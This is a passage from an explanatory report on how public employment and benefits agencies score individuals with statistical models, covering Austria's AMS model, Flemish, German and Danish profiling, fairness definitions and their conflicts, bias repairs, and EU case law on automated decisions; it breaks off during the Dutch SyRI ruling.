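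A project described in *Ethical and computational evaluation of fairness in AI models*, from the Nordic research funder NordForsk, has medical and socio-economic records for everyone over 40 in Denmark, Estonia and Finland, with Sweden to follow. The researchers plan to predict outcomes such as heart attacks and breast cancer, and to compare accuracy across groups that differ in birthplace, income, education, employment, rural residence and other attributes. They will also test five methods meant to make models fairer.

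The team says its prediction tool is less accurate for ethnic minorities, low-income families and people outside big towns, but gives no figures. It attributes this to training data that come mostly from richer, white groups. That could be true of models like Delphi-2M, which was trained on data from volunteers, but it is a poor explanation for the Finnish pension gap, because Vabalas and colleagues used training data from nearly the whole population.

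## Public agencies that score people from their records

A research model's errors harm people only when someone acts on its scores, and public employment services have acted on such scores for about thirty years. When a person registers as unemployed, the service must decide how much help to offer. In many countries a statistical model now estimates how soon that person will find work, which employment services call profiling. Caseworkers can also profile people by judgement or by a fixed rule, such as offering a course to everyone who has been out of work for a set time.

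*Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2021) reports that Australia was among the first countries to profile jobseekers with a model. Its model, introduced in the 1990s, scored each person on 18 weighted facts. Published AUCs for profiling models range from 0.63 to 0.83, well below the FinRegistry model's 0.944 for death. One likely reason is that getting a job depends on vacancies and employers, and a person's records contain little about either. The paper cites Swedish and Swiss work in which models predicted long-term unemployment much better than caseworkers did, so a mediocre model may still improve on the practice it replaces.

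### One job-seeker in Austria's model

Austria published more about its model than most countries did. The Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), the national employment service, began a pilot at the end of 2018 and planned to make the system compulsory for its advisers from January 2021. The research firm Synthesis Forschung built it from AMS's own records. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) describes the method.

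The model has two outcome labels. The short-term label is at least 90 days of unsubsidised work in the seven months after a given date, such as the day someone registers. The long-term label is at least 180 days in two years. AMS used the two estimates to sort people into three groups:

- **Group A** had a short-term chance above 66%. AMS expected them to find work with little help.
- **Group C** had a long-term chance below 25%.
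- **Group B** was everyone else, and AMS planned to spend most of its support on them.

Suppose Jelena, a Serbian citizen aged 34, loses her job in a shop. She finished an apprenticeship, has a small child, and has worked for most of the past four years, with one short spell of unemployment. The published short-term equation adds or subtracts a fixed number for each fact:

| Fact in Jelena's record | Points | Running total |
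|---|---|---|
| Starting value | +0.10 | 0.10 |
| Woman | −0.14 | −0.04 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 | −0.17 |
| Citizen of a country outside the EU | −0.05 | −0.22 |
| Apprenticeship | +0.28 | 0.06 |
| Caring duties | −0.15 | −0.09 |
| Local job market of type 3 (of five) | −0.18 | −0.27 |
| Service occupation | 0 | −0.27 |
| Employed at least 75% of the time | 0 | −0.27 |
| Unemployed in one of the past four years | +0.65 | 0.38 |

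A logistic function turns the total into a probability:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.38)) = 59%

Jelena's chance of working within seven months is 59%, below the 66% needed for group A. The published equation covers only this short-term label, so it can't be used to tell whether she is in group B or C. Group C is for people with less than a 25% chance over two years, though, which is very unlikely for someone with a 59% chance within seven months.

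With an equation this simple, an auditor can measure the effect of an attribute by changing one line and adding up again.

| Change to Jelena's record | Chance |
|---|---|
| None | 59.4% |
| Austrian citizen | 60.6% |
| Citizen of another EU country | 64.3% |
| Man | 66.2% |
| Austrian man | 67.3% |
| Aged 50 or over | 45.3% |
| Local job market of type 4 | 43.3% |
| Health impairment | 42.8% |
| Employed less than 75% of the time | 41.1% |
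| Unemployed in at least three of the past four years | 84.7% |

Changing her sex removes two deductions, because the model counts caring duties only for women. A father with the same child loses no points for caring. The surprising result in the last row probably reflects seasonal work. People who register as unemployed every year are often seasonal workers, for instance in hotels or on building sites, and their employers probably take them back.

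Citizenship changes Jelena's score by only 1.2 points, compared with 18 for her employment history. The 1.2 points are a direct effect, in the sense used earlier for bank transactions. If employers turn down Serbian applicants, some of those applicants will have worked less than 75% of the time, and the model will subtract 0.74 for their employment history rather than their citizenship. Serbian citizens can therefore score far lower than Austrians on average even if the citizenship coefficient is close to zero.

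The equation is also a simplification. AMS looked people up in a table of 81,000 combinations of facts, and everyone with the same combination got the same score. The equation applied only to people with four years of unbroken social-insurance records. AMS used separate models for recent immigrants, young people and people with fragmented careers. In Vienna, 29% of people with fragmented records were placed in group C as soon as they registered, and almost none in group A. Across Austria, 4% of people with full records were placed in group C and 32% in group A. Vienna's job market may explain part of the difference, but people with fragmented records clearly tended to get worse scores.

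### Lower scores and more help for women

The model's published coefficients caused an outcry in Austria because they lowered the scores of women and people from outside the EU. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (2020), the best-known academic critique, argued that groups which had already suffered discrimination were more likely to be placed in group C and so get less support, which would reinforce the inequality.

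Figures from Holl and colleagues support only part of that argument. Among people with full records, 5% of women and 3% of men were in group C when they registered. The difference was much larger in group A, the top group, which included 21% of women and 39% of men. The other 74% of women and 58% of men were in group B, which was to get the most support. The deductions for Jelena's sex and her child likewise keep her out of group A and in the group with better access to courses, while an Austrian man with the same record would get less support.

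Sources disagree about what group C would have lost. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, a study of the Austrian system, Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) write that AMS would refer these people to outside providers and give them no support measures of its own. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, group C kept access to 90–95% of measures and lost only expensive specialised training. A 50-year-old with a back injury who has to retrain for an office job may need one of those expensive courses.

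Another problem is that the model estimates a person's chance of finding work, not how much support would help them. AMS assumed that people in the middle would gain most, but a course may help one person with a 50% chance much more than another. One may need only a certificate that the course provides, while the other lives in a town where nobody is hiring. To allocate courses by their effect, AMS would have needed to estimate that effect, preferably from a trial that assigned places at random.

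### How often the model was right

Holl and colleagues report hit rates. In group A, the hit rate is the share of people who reached 90 days of work. In group C, it is the share who did not reach 180 days.

| People with full records, at registration | Cases | In group C | In group A | Hit rate in C | Hit rate in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 270,000 | 3% | 39% | 85% | 80% |
| Women | 170,000 | 5% | 21% | 84% | 80% |

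The hit rates for men and women are almost identical, but men were more often wrongly refused support when errors are measured as a share of all men and all women. A hit rate covers only the people placed in a group, and far more men than women were in group A, the low-support group. Group A contained 39% of the men, and about a fifth of them did not find enough work. That is roughly 8% of all the men, compared with about 4% of all the women.

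These figures overstate the model's accuracy in two ways. They leave out group B, which contained nearly two-thirds of cases and is the hardest to predict. The case numbers also refer to the cases used to estimate the model, so the hit rates seem to have been measured on the same people.

Achterhold and colleagues rebuilt the version of the model meant for people under 25 and tried it on other people. They used a survey of young job-seekers in Vienna who registered in 2014, linked to administrative records. The data covered 678 people, of whom they kept 30%, about 200, for testing. At the 66% cut-off, the model's accuracy was 67% and its AUC was 0.65. Its other published rates imply that about a third of the test group found work, so a model that predicted nobody would find work would have been right about as often.

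Half of the people the model put in group A did not find enough work. It also recognised only 15% of those who did find work, and would have offered support to the other 85%. Unneeded courses cost AMS money, while denying needed help harms the job-seeker, so which error matters more depends on whose interests one puts first. A cut-off of 66% favours the job-seeker because it lets few people into group A.

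The results by sex were the opposite of what critics had expected. Young women in the test group were 9 percentage points more likely than young men to find work, but the model was 19 points more likely to put them in group A. Among people who did not find work, it wrongly put women in group A more often, again by 19 points. These women would have missed out on support they needed.

The evidence for this gap is thin, however. The published figures imply that the model put about 21% of the women and 2% of the men in group A. In a test group of about 200, that is fewer than 20 women and perhaps two men. The direction may well be right, since the researchers found a larger gap when they trained their own model, but the size could easily differ in another sample. The result doesn't contradict the national figures, which cover all ages and show men in group A more often.

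Achterhold and colleagues then tried to narrow the gap. The most effective method for the Austrian model was to adjust its decisions separately for each sex, which cut the difference in wrongly assigned group A places from 19 points to 4. But accuracy fell from 67% to 64%, and the share of group A who found work fell from 50% to 38%. This looks like a poor fix, because it also put more people of both sexes in the wrong group. Giving some training examples more weight worked better for the researchers' own model, reducing the gap from 23 points to 9 and lowering accuracy from 69% to 66%.

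Any test on past job-seekers is weakened by the help caseworkers had already given them, a problem that affects mortality models less. If an adviser sent someone on a course and they then found work, the record shows that they found work, and the model learns that people like them don't need help. About 28% of the young Viennese had taken part in a measure funded by AMS in the four years before the survey, and leaving them out changed the results only modestly. But the help that matters most is what they received after registering, which the researchers could not observe.

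### Advisers who could overrule the score

AMS always maintained that its advisers made the decisions. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, noted in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023) that the score ignored facts such as motivation, debts, addiction and housing. Advisers were supposed to take these into account during an interview. PPC Land describes several safeguards. Advisers could correct a score, and the system could not later overwrite the correction. A colleague in each office checked scores that looked implausible. Offices also tracked corrections so that managers could step in if an adviser accepted every score.

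In its training slides, AMS (2020) described the score as a "second opinion" and listed two exceptions to the rule that advisers decide a person's group. An AMS rule could set the group, as it did for young people and for people who had already been promised a job, or a procedure called the *Perspektivencheck* could reach a different result from the adviser's.

Austria's data protection authority doubted that advisers would use their freedom to change the scores. It argued that AMS had shortened the time for interviews, so advisers might adopt the scores routinely. The court that finally decided the case saw no sign of this. Safeguards of this kind allow advisers to disagree with a score, but finding out how often they did so requires a count. AMS had the data to publish the share of scores that advisers changed, separately for men and women and for each citizenship group, and whether the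 changes made the predictions more accurate. If advisers were less willing to raise the scores of non-EU citizens, for instance, a modest bias in the model could have become a large one in the decisions.

The way a service introduces a model may also affect how its staff treat it. *Profilering af ledige*, a comparison by the Danish social research centre VIVE from before Denmark built its own tool, found that Swedish caseworkers in particular felt they had lost autonomy. Caseworkers resisted less in Australia and Ireland, where a statistical model alone did the profiling. VIVE suggests that caseworkers there did not see profiling as part of their job. It also points out that Swedish and German caseworkers have more education and a stronger background in social work, which may make a computer's assessment seem less useful to them. Staff who resist little may only have stopped looking at the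 scores critically, so low resistance does not show that a system works well.

Job-seekers were less able than advisers to make corrections. An adviser who disagreed with a client about the client's prospects had to record the disagreement. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' *AMS algorithm* also recommended a right for people to see their data and to object, and public consultation before any service adopts such a system.

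The Austrian system never went into compulsory use. The data protection authority banned it in August 2020, which led to five years of litigation. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) records that AMS won in September 2025 and adds that the ruling supports the tool's continued use, but there is no tool left to use. Johannes Kopf, the head of AMS, said the service had to delete everything in 2020 and lost almost all of an investment of about 2.5 million euros, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. Kopf ruled out reviving it and said one would probably use AI today instead of regression.

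### Errors by origin in Flanders

Desiere and Struyven (2020), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to classify Jobseekers*, tested whether a profiling model makes more mistakes about people of foreign origin, a question the Austrian documents do not answer. The model, developed by VDAB, the Flemish employment service in Belgium, predicted whether jobseekers would be unemployed for more than six months. Among those who found a job within that time, people of foreign origin were 2.6 times as likely as others to have been wrongly classified as high-risk, at the cut-off that made the model most accurate.

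The Flemish model had no field for origin, but its inputs included language skills, which correlate closely with origin. This is a deployed example of the proxies described earlier. Disabled and older job-seekers, as well as migrants, got more false alarms.

Desiere and Struyven compared the model with a simple rule of the kind that services used before. The rule was less accurate but also less unequal. Within the model, the cut-offs that made it more accurate also widened the gap. Raising the cut-off so that only people at very high risk were flagged reduced the share of minorities among those flagged. The model must also have missed more people who needed help, so a smaller gap is not automatically better for minority job-seekers.

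A ratio of 2.6 can describe very different error rates. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of job-finders of Belgian origin, it would have wrongly flagged 26% of those of foreign origin, but if it wrongly flagged only 2% of the Belgian-origin group, the rate for the foreign-origin group would be about 5%. The ratio also doesn't show that the model overestimates any individual's risk, because even a well-calibrated score will produce such a gap if long-term unemployment is more common in one group.

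Belga News Agency's *Less than one-fifth of Flemish unemployed have a good chance* reports that VDAB later scored all 213,429 unemployed people then on its register. VDAB combined an AI model with staff assessments and rated only 18% of job-seekers as having a better than even chance of finding work within six months.

### Three ways to choose from the same list in Germany

In Germany, caseworkers still did nearly all the profiling when Kern and colleagues studied it in 2021, so the researchers' models were an experiment to see what a statistical system would do. The models predicted unemployment of more than a year from administrative records of jobs, benefits and job searches. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) used German records of the same kind, covering 553,980 spells of unemployment that 274,515 people began between 2010 and 2015. About 15% of the spells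 lasted longer than a year.

Kern and colleagues trained four types of model, from ordinary logistic regression to boosted trees. Then they applied three policies to each model's scores: support the 10% of people at highest risk, support the top 25%, or support the middle 50%. The models were about equally accurate, but the policies had very different consequences for women and non-Germans.

Suppose a model ranks 1,000 job-seekers by risk, and 200 of them are non-German. Of the non-Germans, 40 are in the top tenth, another 45 in the rest of the top quarter, 80 in the middle half and 35 in the bottom quarter.

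| Who gets support | Non-Germans supported | Germans supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% by risk | 20% | 7.5% |
| Top 25% by risk | 42.5% | 20.6% |
| Middle 50% by risk | 40% | 52.5% |

The model, data and ranking are the same in every row. A non-German job-seeker does better than a German one if the service helps those at highest risk, and worse if it helps those in the middle, as Austria intended to do. An auditor who examined only the model could not tell which of the two would do better.

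The German study compared how often each policy selects people from each group, while the Flemish study compared how often the predictions were wrong about them, so there is no German figure comparable to the 2.6. Achterhold and colleagues say the models tend to reinforce existing differences between German men and both women and non-Germans.

### Origin as an input in Denmark

Denmark's national profiling tool, in operation since the end of 2015, used claimants' origin directly. The fullest account of it is Institut for Menneskerettigheder's *Klage til Ligebehandlingsnævnet* (2020), a complaint from the country's human rights institute to its equal-treatment board. The tool belongs to the labour-market agency STAR and covers people who claim unemployment insurance benefit. A newly unemployed person answers ten online questions about themselves, their education and their job search. The system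 adds facts from the registers, and a machine-learning model compares the person with earlier claimants to predict whether they will be out of work for more than six months.

One of those register facts was origin as Statistics Denmark defines it. The tool divided people into two categories. The first contained immigrants from all countries and the descendants of non-Western immigrants, and the second contained people of Danish origin and the descendants of Western immigrants. The descendant from France in the first section would have been in the second category, while someone born in the same hospital to two Turkish citizens from Ankara would have been in the first.

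One claimant quoted in the complaint could not see why origin was relevant to a Danish citizen with a degree in political science. Another, who had gone to school in Denmark and spoke perfect Danish, met a caseworker who could not understand why the tool had put this person in the risk group. These two accounts don't show how often the tool was wrong about non-Western descendants in general. The institute objected to the use of origin as such, and would have done so even if the tool had been equally accurate for every group. In its view, job centres may consider that some groups are at higher risk when they plan their work, but not when they decide what to offer or demand of one person.

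The Danish tool immediately showed claimants and their caseworkers whether the claimant was in the risk group. The consequences were not clear-cut, but the law behind the tool provided for earlier and more intensive contact, with more frequent interviews and placements with employers. Claimants have a duty to take part in this help, and those who miss the interviews can lose their benefit.

STAR and the employment minister defended the tool as an aid to conversation. It made no automatic decisions and had no direct effect on anyone's benefit, and people who did not fill in the form were not profiled. The institute replied that claimants had no real choice about the form, because the web page said it would help the service to handle their case "as well as possible" and did not mention that it was optional or that it used their origin. Some job centres that tested the tool had already dropped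 it because they found it stigmatising and unhelpful when talking to people.

### When a high score brings an investigation

The other common use of scores is to choose whose benefits to check. Achterhold and colleagues mention Dutch systems for predicting welfare fraud as an example of profiling that leads to severe penalties. The student-grant checks that Holstege and colleagues audited also used scores this way.

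In an employment service, a false alarm might lead to an unnecessary course, while in a benefits check it leads to an investigation of someone who has done nothing wrong. The table compares the two using invented numbers. Each group has 1,000 people, 200 of whom have the outcome (long-term unemployment or fraud). The model flags 60% of those 200 in the first group and 35% in the second. Its false positive rates are 26% and 10%, which gives the ratio of 2.6 found in Flanders.

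| | Foreign-born | Native-born | In a job service | In a fraud check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, without the outcome | 208 | 80 | Offered help they don't need | Investigated though honest |
| Not flagged, with the outcome | 80 | 130 | Left without help | Not caught |

In the job service, the group with more false alarms is arguably better off, because more of its members get help they don't need and fewer of those who need help are missed. The native-born have more reason to complain, since 130 of them face long unemployment without support. The foreign-born are worse off in the fraud check, which investigates more of their honest members and catches more of their dishonest ones than it would in an equally dishonest group of natives.

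The cut-off should also depend on how bad each kind of error is. By the cost formula in the first section, a service that considers leaving someone without help four times as bad as giving an unneeded course should flag everyone with a score above 20%. An agency that considers investigating an honest family four times as bad as missing a fraud should flag only those above 80%. A person with a score of 50% should then be offered a course but not investigated.

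The two uses overlap. American states have had to profile unemployment claimants since the 1990s. Claimants whom the model expects to use up their benefit must attend workshops, while officials monitor whether they remain eligible. Denmark's compulsory interviews work similarly. One of the Flemish study's researchers makes the same point in slides collected in Maynooth University's *Digitalisation in Public Employment and Guidance Services*, saying that the harm done by a discriminatory model depends on whether the service supports job-seekers or monitors them. A false alarm that leads to an optional course wastes a little money. If the course is compulsory and people lose their income for missing it, the false alarm is closer to the Dutch kind.

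Mistakes are also easier to find in employment predictions than in fraud predictions. An employment service learns what happened to everybody, because a new job appears in the social-insurance records whether or not the service flagged the person. Desiere and Struyven could therefore count false alarms. Fraud appears in the records only if someone looks for it, so a benefits agency could produce comparable estimates only by running the kind of random checks described earlier, and most of the people it checked would be honest.

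## Fairness rules and legal limits for decisions about individuals

The Flemish model gave more false alarms for job-seekers of foreign origin. Whether that is unfair depends on what the employment service should have made equal across groups. Computer scientists have proposed dozens of definitions of fairness, and most of those that compare groups are versions of three rules.

### What each rule makes equal

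| Rule | What has to be the same in every group | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | The share of people the model flags | Statistical parity, demographic parity |
| Equal error rates | The true positive rate and the false positive rate | Equalised odds, or equal opportunity if only the true positive rate has to match |
| Equal precision | The share of flagged people who have the outcome | Predictive parity |

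Equal calibration applies the same idea to scores instead of flags, but it doesn't guarantee equal precision. Suppose a model flags everyone above 50%, and the flagged people in one group all score 90% while those in another all score 60%. If both sets of scores are calibrated, the flags are right 90% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second.

### Why the rules conflict

Take a group of N people with base rate p. The model correctly flags TPR × p × N of them and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − p) × N, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Statisticians also call precision the positive predictive value (PPV), and there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags for every correct one. Therefore

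FPR × (1 − p) = TPR × p × (1 − PPV)/PPV

and dividing by 1 − p gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this formula in 2017. If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows two groups of 1,000 people, both with a precision of 0.5 and a true positive rate of 0.6.

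| | Base rate 20% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 200 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 120 | 60 |
| False flags | 120 | 60 |
| People flagged | 24% | 12% |
| False positive rate | 120/800 = 15% | 60/900 = 6.7% |

An agency could instead hold both groups' false positive rates at 10% and keep their true positive rates at 60%. The first group would then have 80 false flags and the second 90, so precision would be 60% in the first and 40% in the second. A caseworker who knew this would have good reason to take a flag less seriously for someone in the second group.

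The conflict between error rates and precision disappears if the base rates are equal or the model makes no mistakes. But even a flawless model would break the rule of equal selection rates here, because it would flag 20% of one group and 10% of the other.

McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *Fairness Theatre*, a study of early-warning systems, which predict which students will fail to finish so that advisers can contact them. They used the records of 168,550 first-semester students at a public college in Ontario and built a model of the type the college had bought from a supplier. Its 46 inputs included school grades, part of the postcode, citizenship, age and gender. A student counted as a success if they completed their programme in the permitted time. The table covers the 42,138 students they kept for testing. The base rates and precision are not in the study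 but follow from the rates it reports.

| | Domestic students | International students |
|---|---|---|
| Did not complete | 34% | 16% |
| Flagged as at risk | 24% | 8% |
| Flagged students who did not complete (precision) | 79% | 81% |
| Non-completers whom the model flagged | 56% | 44% |
| Completers whom the model flagged | 7.9% | 1.9% |

Flagged students in both groups were almost equally likely to be heading for failure. But among students who were doing fine, domestic students were four times as likely as international students to be flagged, and the model was more likely to miss international students who were heading for failure. The model could therefore be called fair by precision but not by error rates.

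The same disagreement made these rules famous in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White ones as higher risk. The company that made COMPAS replied that defendants with the same score had about the same chance of rearrest in both groups. Both were largely right about the numbers, which was possible because the recorded rearrest rates of the two groups differed.

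### The case for each rule

Requiring equal selection rates makes most sense when nobody trusts the labels. In the earlier example of two equally dishonest groups, a benefits agency found twice as much fraud in group A because it checked twice as many people there. An auditor with only those records cannot calculate true error rates or precision, but can still count how many people the agency checks in each group. The rule also suits a service that everyone has a similar claim to. It works badly when needs differ. If poor pensioners are twice as likely as rich ones to need a home visit, offering visits to equal shares of both groups leaves out many poor people who need one. An agency can satisfy the rule dishonestly, for example by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other.

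Equal error rates protect people from the consequences of a mistake. An honest claimant has done nothing to invite an investigation, and it seems wrong for their risk of one to depend on their group. But the rule needs reliable labels, and a false positive rate depends on who else is in the group. In the example above, the model wrongly flagged 60 of 900 people in the group with the lower base rate. If the agency extended its checks to another 900 people in that group who obviously had no chance of the outcome, the rate would fall from 6.7% to 3.3%, but the 60 people wrongly flagged would be no better off.

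Calibration and equal precision let officials interpret a score the same way for every group. If a score of 30% meant a 40% risk for immigrants and a 20% risk for everyone else, a single cut-off would send help to the wrong people. But a calibrated score can miss differences in risk between individuals. Suppose half the residents of a district have a 20% risk and half have none. A model that gives everyone a score of 10% is calibrated, but at a cut-off of 15% it flags no one, including the people at real risk. A score can also be calibrated for the wrong outcome, as the American hospital algorithm was for cost.

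These arguments suggest different fairness rules for different decisions. When a flag leads to an investigation, error rates among honest people matter most, provided that random checks have produced reliable labels. When a flag leads to help, the share of people in need whom the model misses matters more. For a planner who only adds up scores, calibration is usually enough.

### Judging one person by the average

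A model could satisfy any of these rules and a person could still object that it judged them by what other people had done. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave a well-known example in 1977. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 have paid. A model that gave each spectator a 50.1% chance of having sneaked in would be perfectly calibrated, and civil courts normally need only a probability above one half. Yet few people think the organisers should win a case against a spectator picked at random.

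One explanation is that the evidence would be the same whether or not this spectator had paid, whereas a witness who saw them climb the fence would probably not have reported it if they had paid. The same distinction is useful for register data. Undeclared wages appear in tax records because the claimant earned them, but a claimant's municipality would be the same whether or not they were honest. The objection is therefore much stronger against a fraud model that relies on records like municipality, even if both kinds of record improve its accuracy equally.

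The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in a 2003 book that nearly all judgement involves generalising. An official who decides to believe a witness relies on how often similar witnesses are right, and a caseworker without a model relies on memories of similar clients. That seems correct, so "you judged me by an average" can't be a complete objection. But it doesn't settle which averages are acceptable, or for which decisions.

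There is also no single average to use for a given person. Suppose that 1.2% of women of Maria's age die within four years, 2.0% of barbers do, and 3.1% of people with a recent spell of sick leave do. Maria belongs to all three groups, and her score depends on how a model combines these figures. Equally good models can combine them differently. In the Dutch birth contest, the other four top models together found about four in ten of the parents whom the winning model missed.

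Courts and tribunals have barred some uses of group averages in decisions about individuals. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums, with effect from December 2012, although it is well documented that women live longer on average. In 2018 Finland's non-discrimination tribunal considered the case of a man who had been refused a loan for an online purchase. The credit company had scored him by his sex, mother tongue, age and place of residence without looking at his own finances. It acknowledged that a woman, or a Swedish speaker, would have got the loan. The tribunal prohibited the practice and set a conditional fine of €100,000.

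The EU's equality directives cover sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. They do not list income or occupation, so a life insurer that charged barbers more than surgeons would normally be within the law. Origin is only partly covered. The directive on race excludes differences in treatment based on nationality, and in 2017 the Court of Justice held, in a Danish case about a car loan, that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish their ethnic origin. A model that uses citizenship or birthplace may therefore fall outside a rule that would apply to one using ethnicity, although the records concern many of the same people.

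### Repairs and their costs

Deleting the attribute is the simplest fix, but it left the Finnish pension gap and most of the Bristol gaps in place. Developers can also reweight the training examples, set separate thresholds, or choose a better label.

**Reweighting.** A common method gives each training example the weight

weight = (share of people in the group × share of people with the label) / share of people who have both

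Suppose two groups are the same size and have base rates of 20% and 10%, so 15% of all people have the outcome. People in the first group who have the outcome make up 10% of the total and get a weight of 0.5 × 0.15 / 0.10 = 0.75. People in the second group who have it make up 5% and get a weight of 0.5 × 0.15 / 0.05 = 1.5. After weighting, 15% of each group in the training data have the outcome.

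That correction is sensible if the records differ because the groups were checked unequally. If the difference is real, the model will underestimate risk in the first group and overestimate it in the second. Among young job-seekers in Vienna, reweighting more than halved a gap in errors between women and men but lowered accuracy by about three points. This is one of the better results for any method of correcting bias.

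**Separate thresholds and changed predictions.** McConvey and colleagues tested six methods that work on a finished model's output. A college that buys a system from a supplier often has no other option, because it cannot see or retrain the model. The table shows four sets of results. In each cell, the first figure is for domestic students and the second for international students.

| Method | Flagged as at risk | Non-completers missed | Completers wrongly flagged |
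|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 24% / 8% | 44% / 56% | 8% / 2% |
| Reversing uncertain predictions by group | 29% / 8% | 38% / 58% | 12% / 2% |
| Replacing predictions that a second model judges biased | 24% / 4% | 44% / 77% | 8% / 1% |
| Separate thresholds, aiming to flag half of each group | 53% / 56% | 16% / 9% | 37% / 50% |

The two methods in the middle rows widened the gap in flags. The researchers' implementations of both treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one and changed its predictions to "likely to succeed". At this college the smaller group was the international students, whom the model already flagged least. With the second method, the share of international non-completers missed rose from 56% to 77%.

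When the researchers instead favoured the group with the lower predicted success rate, reversing uncertain predictions cut the gap in flag rates from 16.1 points to 8.6. It did so partly by flagging fewer domestic students, and the share of domestic non-completers it missed rose from 44% to 50%. The other method changed no predictions.

Separate thresholds nearly equalised selection rates, but precision fell from 79% to 54% for domestic students and from 81% to 25% for international students. The researchers describe this as equalising harm, which seems too harsh because the method found far more of the students who needed help. The problem is that flagging half of 3,000 new students would give each of the 15 advisers about 100 people to contact in the first weeks of term. Flagging that many might be reasonable if the help were an automatic invitation to a free tutorial.

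A different method gave successful women and men nearly the same chance of being correctly classified. The gap fell from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3 because the method predicted success for nearly everyone. It missed 84% of the women who did not complete, up from 56%, and 73% of the men, up from 41%. For every 1,000 women, it missed about 60 more who did not complete and wrongly flagged 25 fewer.

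Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell called this kind of result "levelling down" in a 2023 paper on fair machine learning. A repair can satisfy an equality rule by making the model worse for the better-served group, and sometimes for both groups, without helping anyone who was badly served. The Ontario method spared some women a needless meeting, but a college that bought the system to find struggling students would have lost most of the system's value. An agency can detect levelling down by publishing each group's error rates before and after a repair, instead of only the gap between them.

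The Ontario results are less informative about small groups. McConvey and colleagues conclude that no method served students of unknown gender better. But the test data contain only 42 such students, and the published rates imply that 18 of them completed, so an increase from 66.7% to 72.2% in the share of those 18 correctly classified is one student. The study also covers only one college and uses a copy of the supplier's type of model, so other institutions are more likely to see failures in the same direction than the same figures.

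Changing the label can help both groups because it changes what the model predicts, and it greatly reduced the bias in the American hospital case. The Ontario label could also be improved. It counts students as unsuccessful whether they transfer to another institution, run out of money or fail their exams, though these students need different help and some need none. McConvey and colleagues kept the label because the college uses it, and did not test an alternative. Changing a label usually requires collecting new information, such as why a student left, whereas changing a threshold takes a minute.

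### Automated decisions and credit scores in EU law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply to decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented.

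In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to make a contract. Agencies and companies had long assumed that a score was only preparation for a decision. In this case, a lender had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the ruling as the court's first interpretation of Article 22.

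The court wanted to close a gap, because if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ, and the lender might not know how it was calculated. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 now fall on the agency that calculates the score as well as on the lender. The ruling did not ban credit scoring. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which was to decide whether a German exemption allows it.

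For public agencies, much depends on how "strongly" is interpreted. In the German case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time, but the court set no percentage as a threshold. In the Austrian case, the employment service won because the court accepted that its advisers really made the decisions. Most agencies are likely to fall between these two. *The use of artificial intelligence by public authorities*, guidance from the Danish data protection authority (Datatilsynet), treats a system as decision support only if a human independently assesses the information behind the decision and has the authority to overrule the system. It adds that selecting people for tax or benefit checks can sometimes affect them enough to fall under Article 22. It also warns that public authorities generally can't rely on consent and need a law that allows automated decisions.

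The next important ruling concerned what people may learn about their scores. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the press release on the judgment, states that an explanation of such a decision must allow the person to understand and challenge it. The firm does not have to hand over its algorithm, and a page of formulas would not be enough. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* adds that a firm claiming business secrecy must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

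The judgment suggests that it may be enough to tell a person how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. This is easy for a simple equation, and the table of changes to Jelena's record in the previous section is an explanation of this kind. It would be much harder for life2vec, because changing one token can produce a record that no real person has.

An individual explanation also can't reveal unequal accuracy. Jelena could find out how much her citizenship counted against her but not whether the model is more often wrong about Serbian citizens, because that requires other people's records and outcomes. Article 22 may also change. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the European Commission published a separate package on data rules in November 2025. It included a rewording of Article 22, so an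 agency should check the current text before relying on these judgments.

### The Dutch SyRI ruling

In 2020 a Dutch court used human rights law to stop SyRI (System Risk Indication), a public scoring system. SyRI let authorities link 17 categories of records, including work, taxes, benefits, housing and debts, to identify people to investigate for fraud. Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued the state. On 5 February the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

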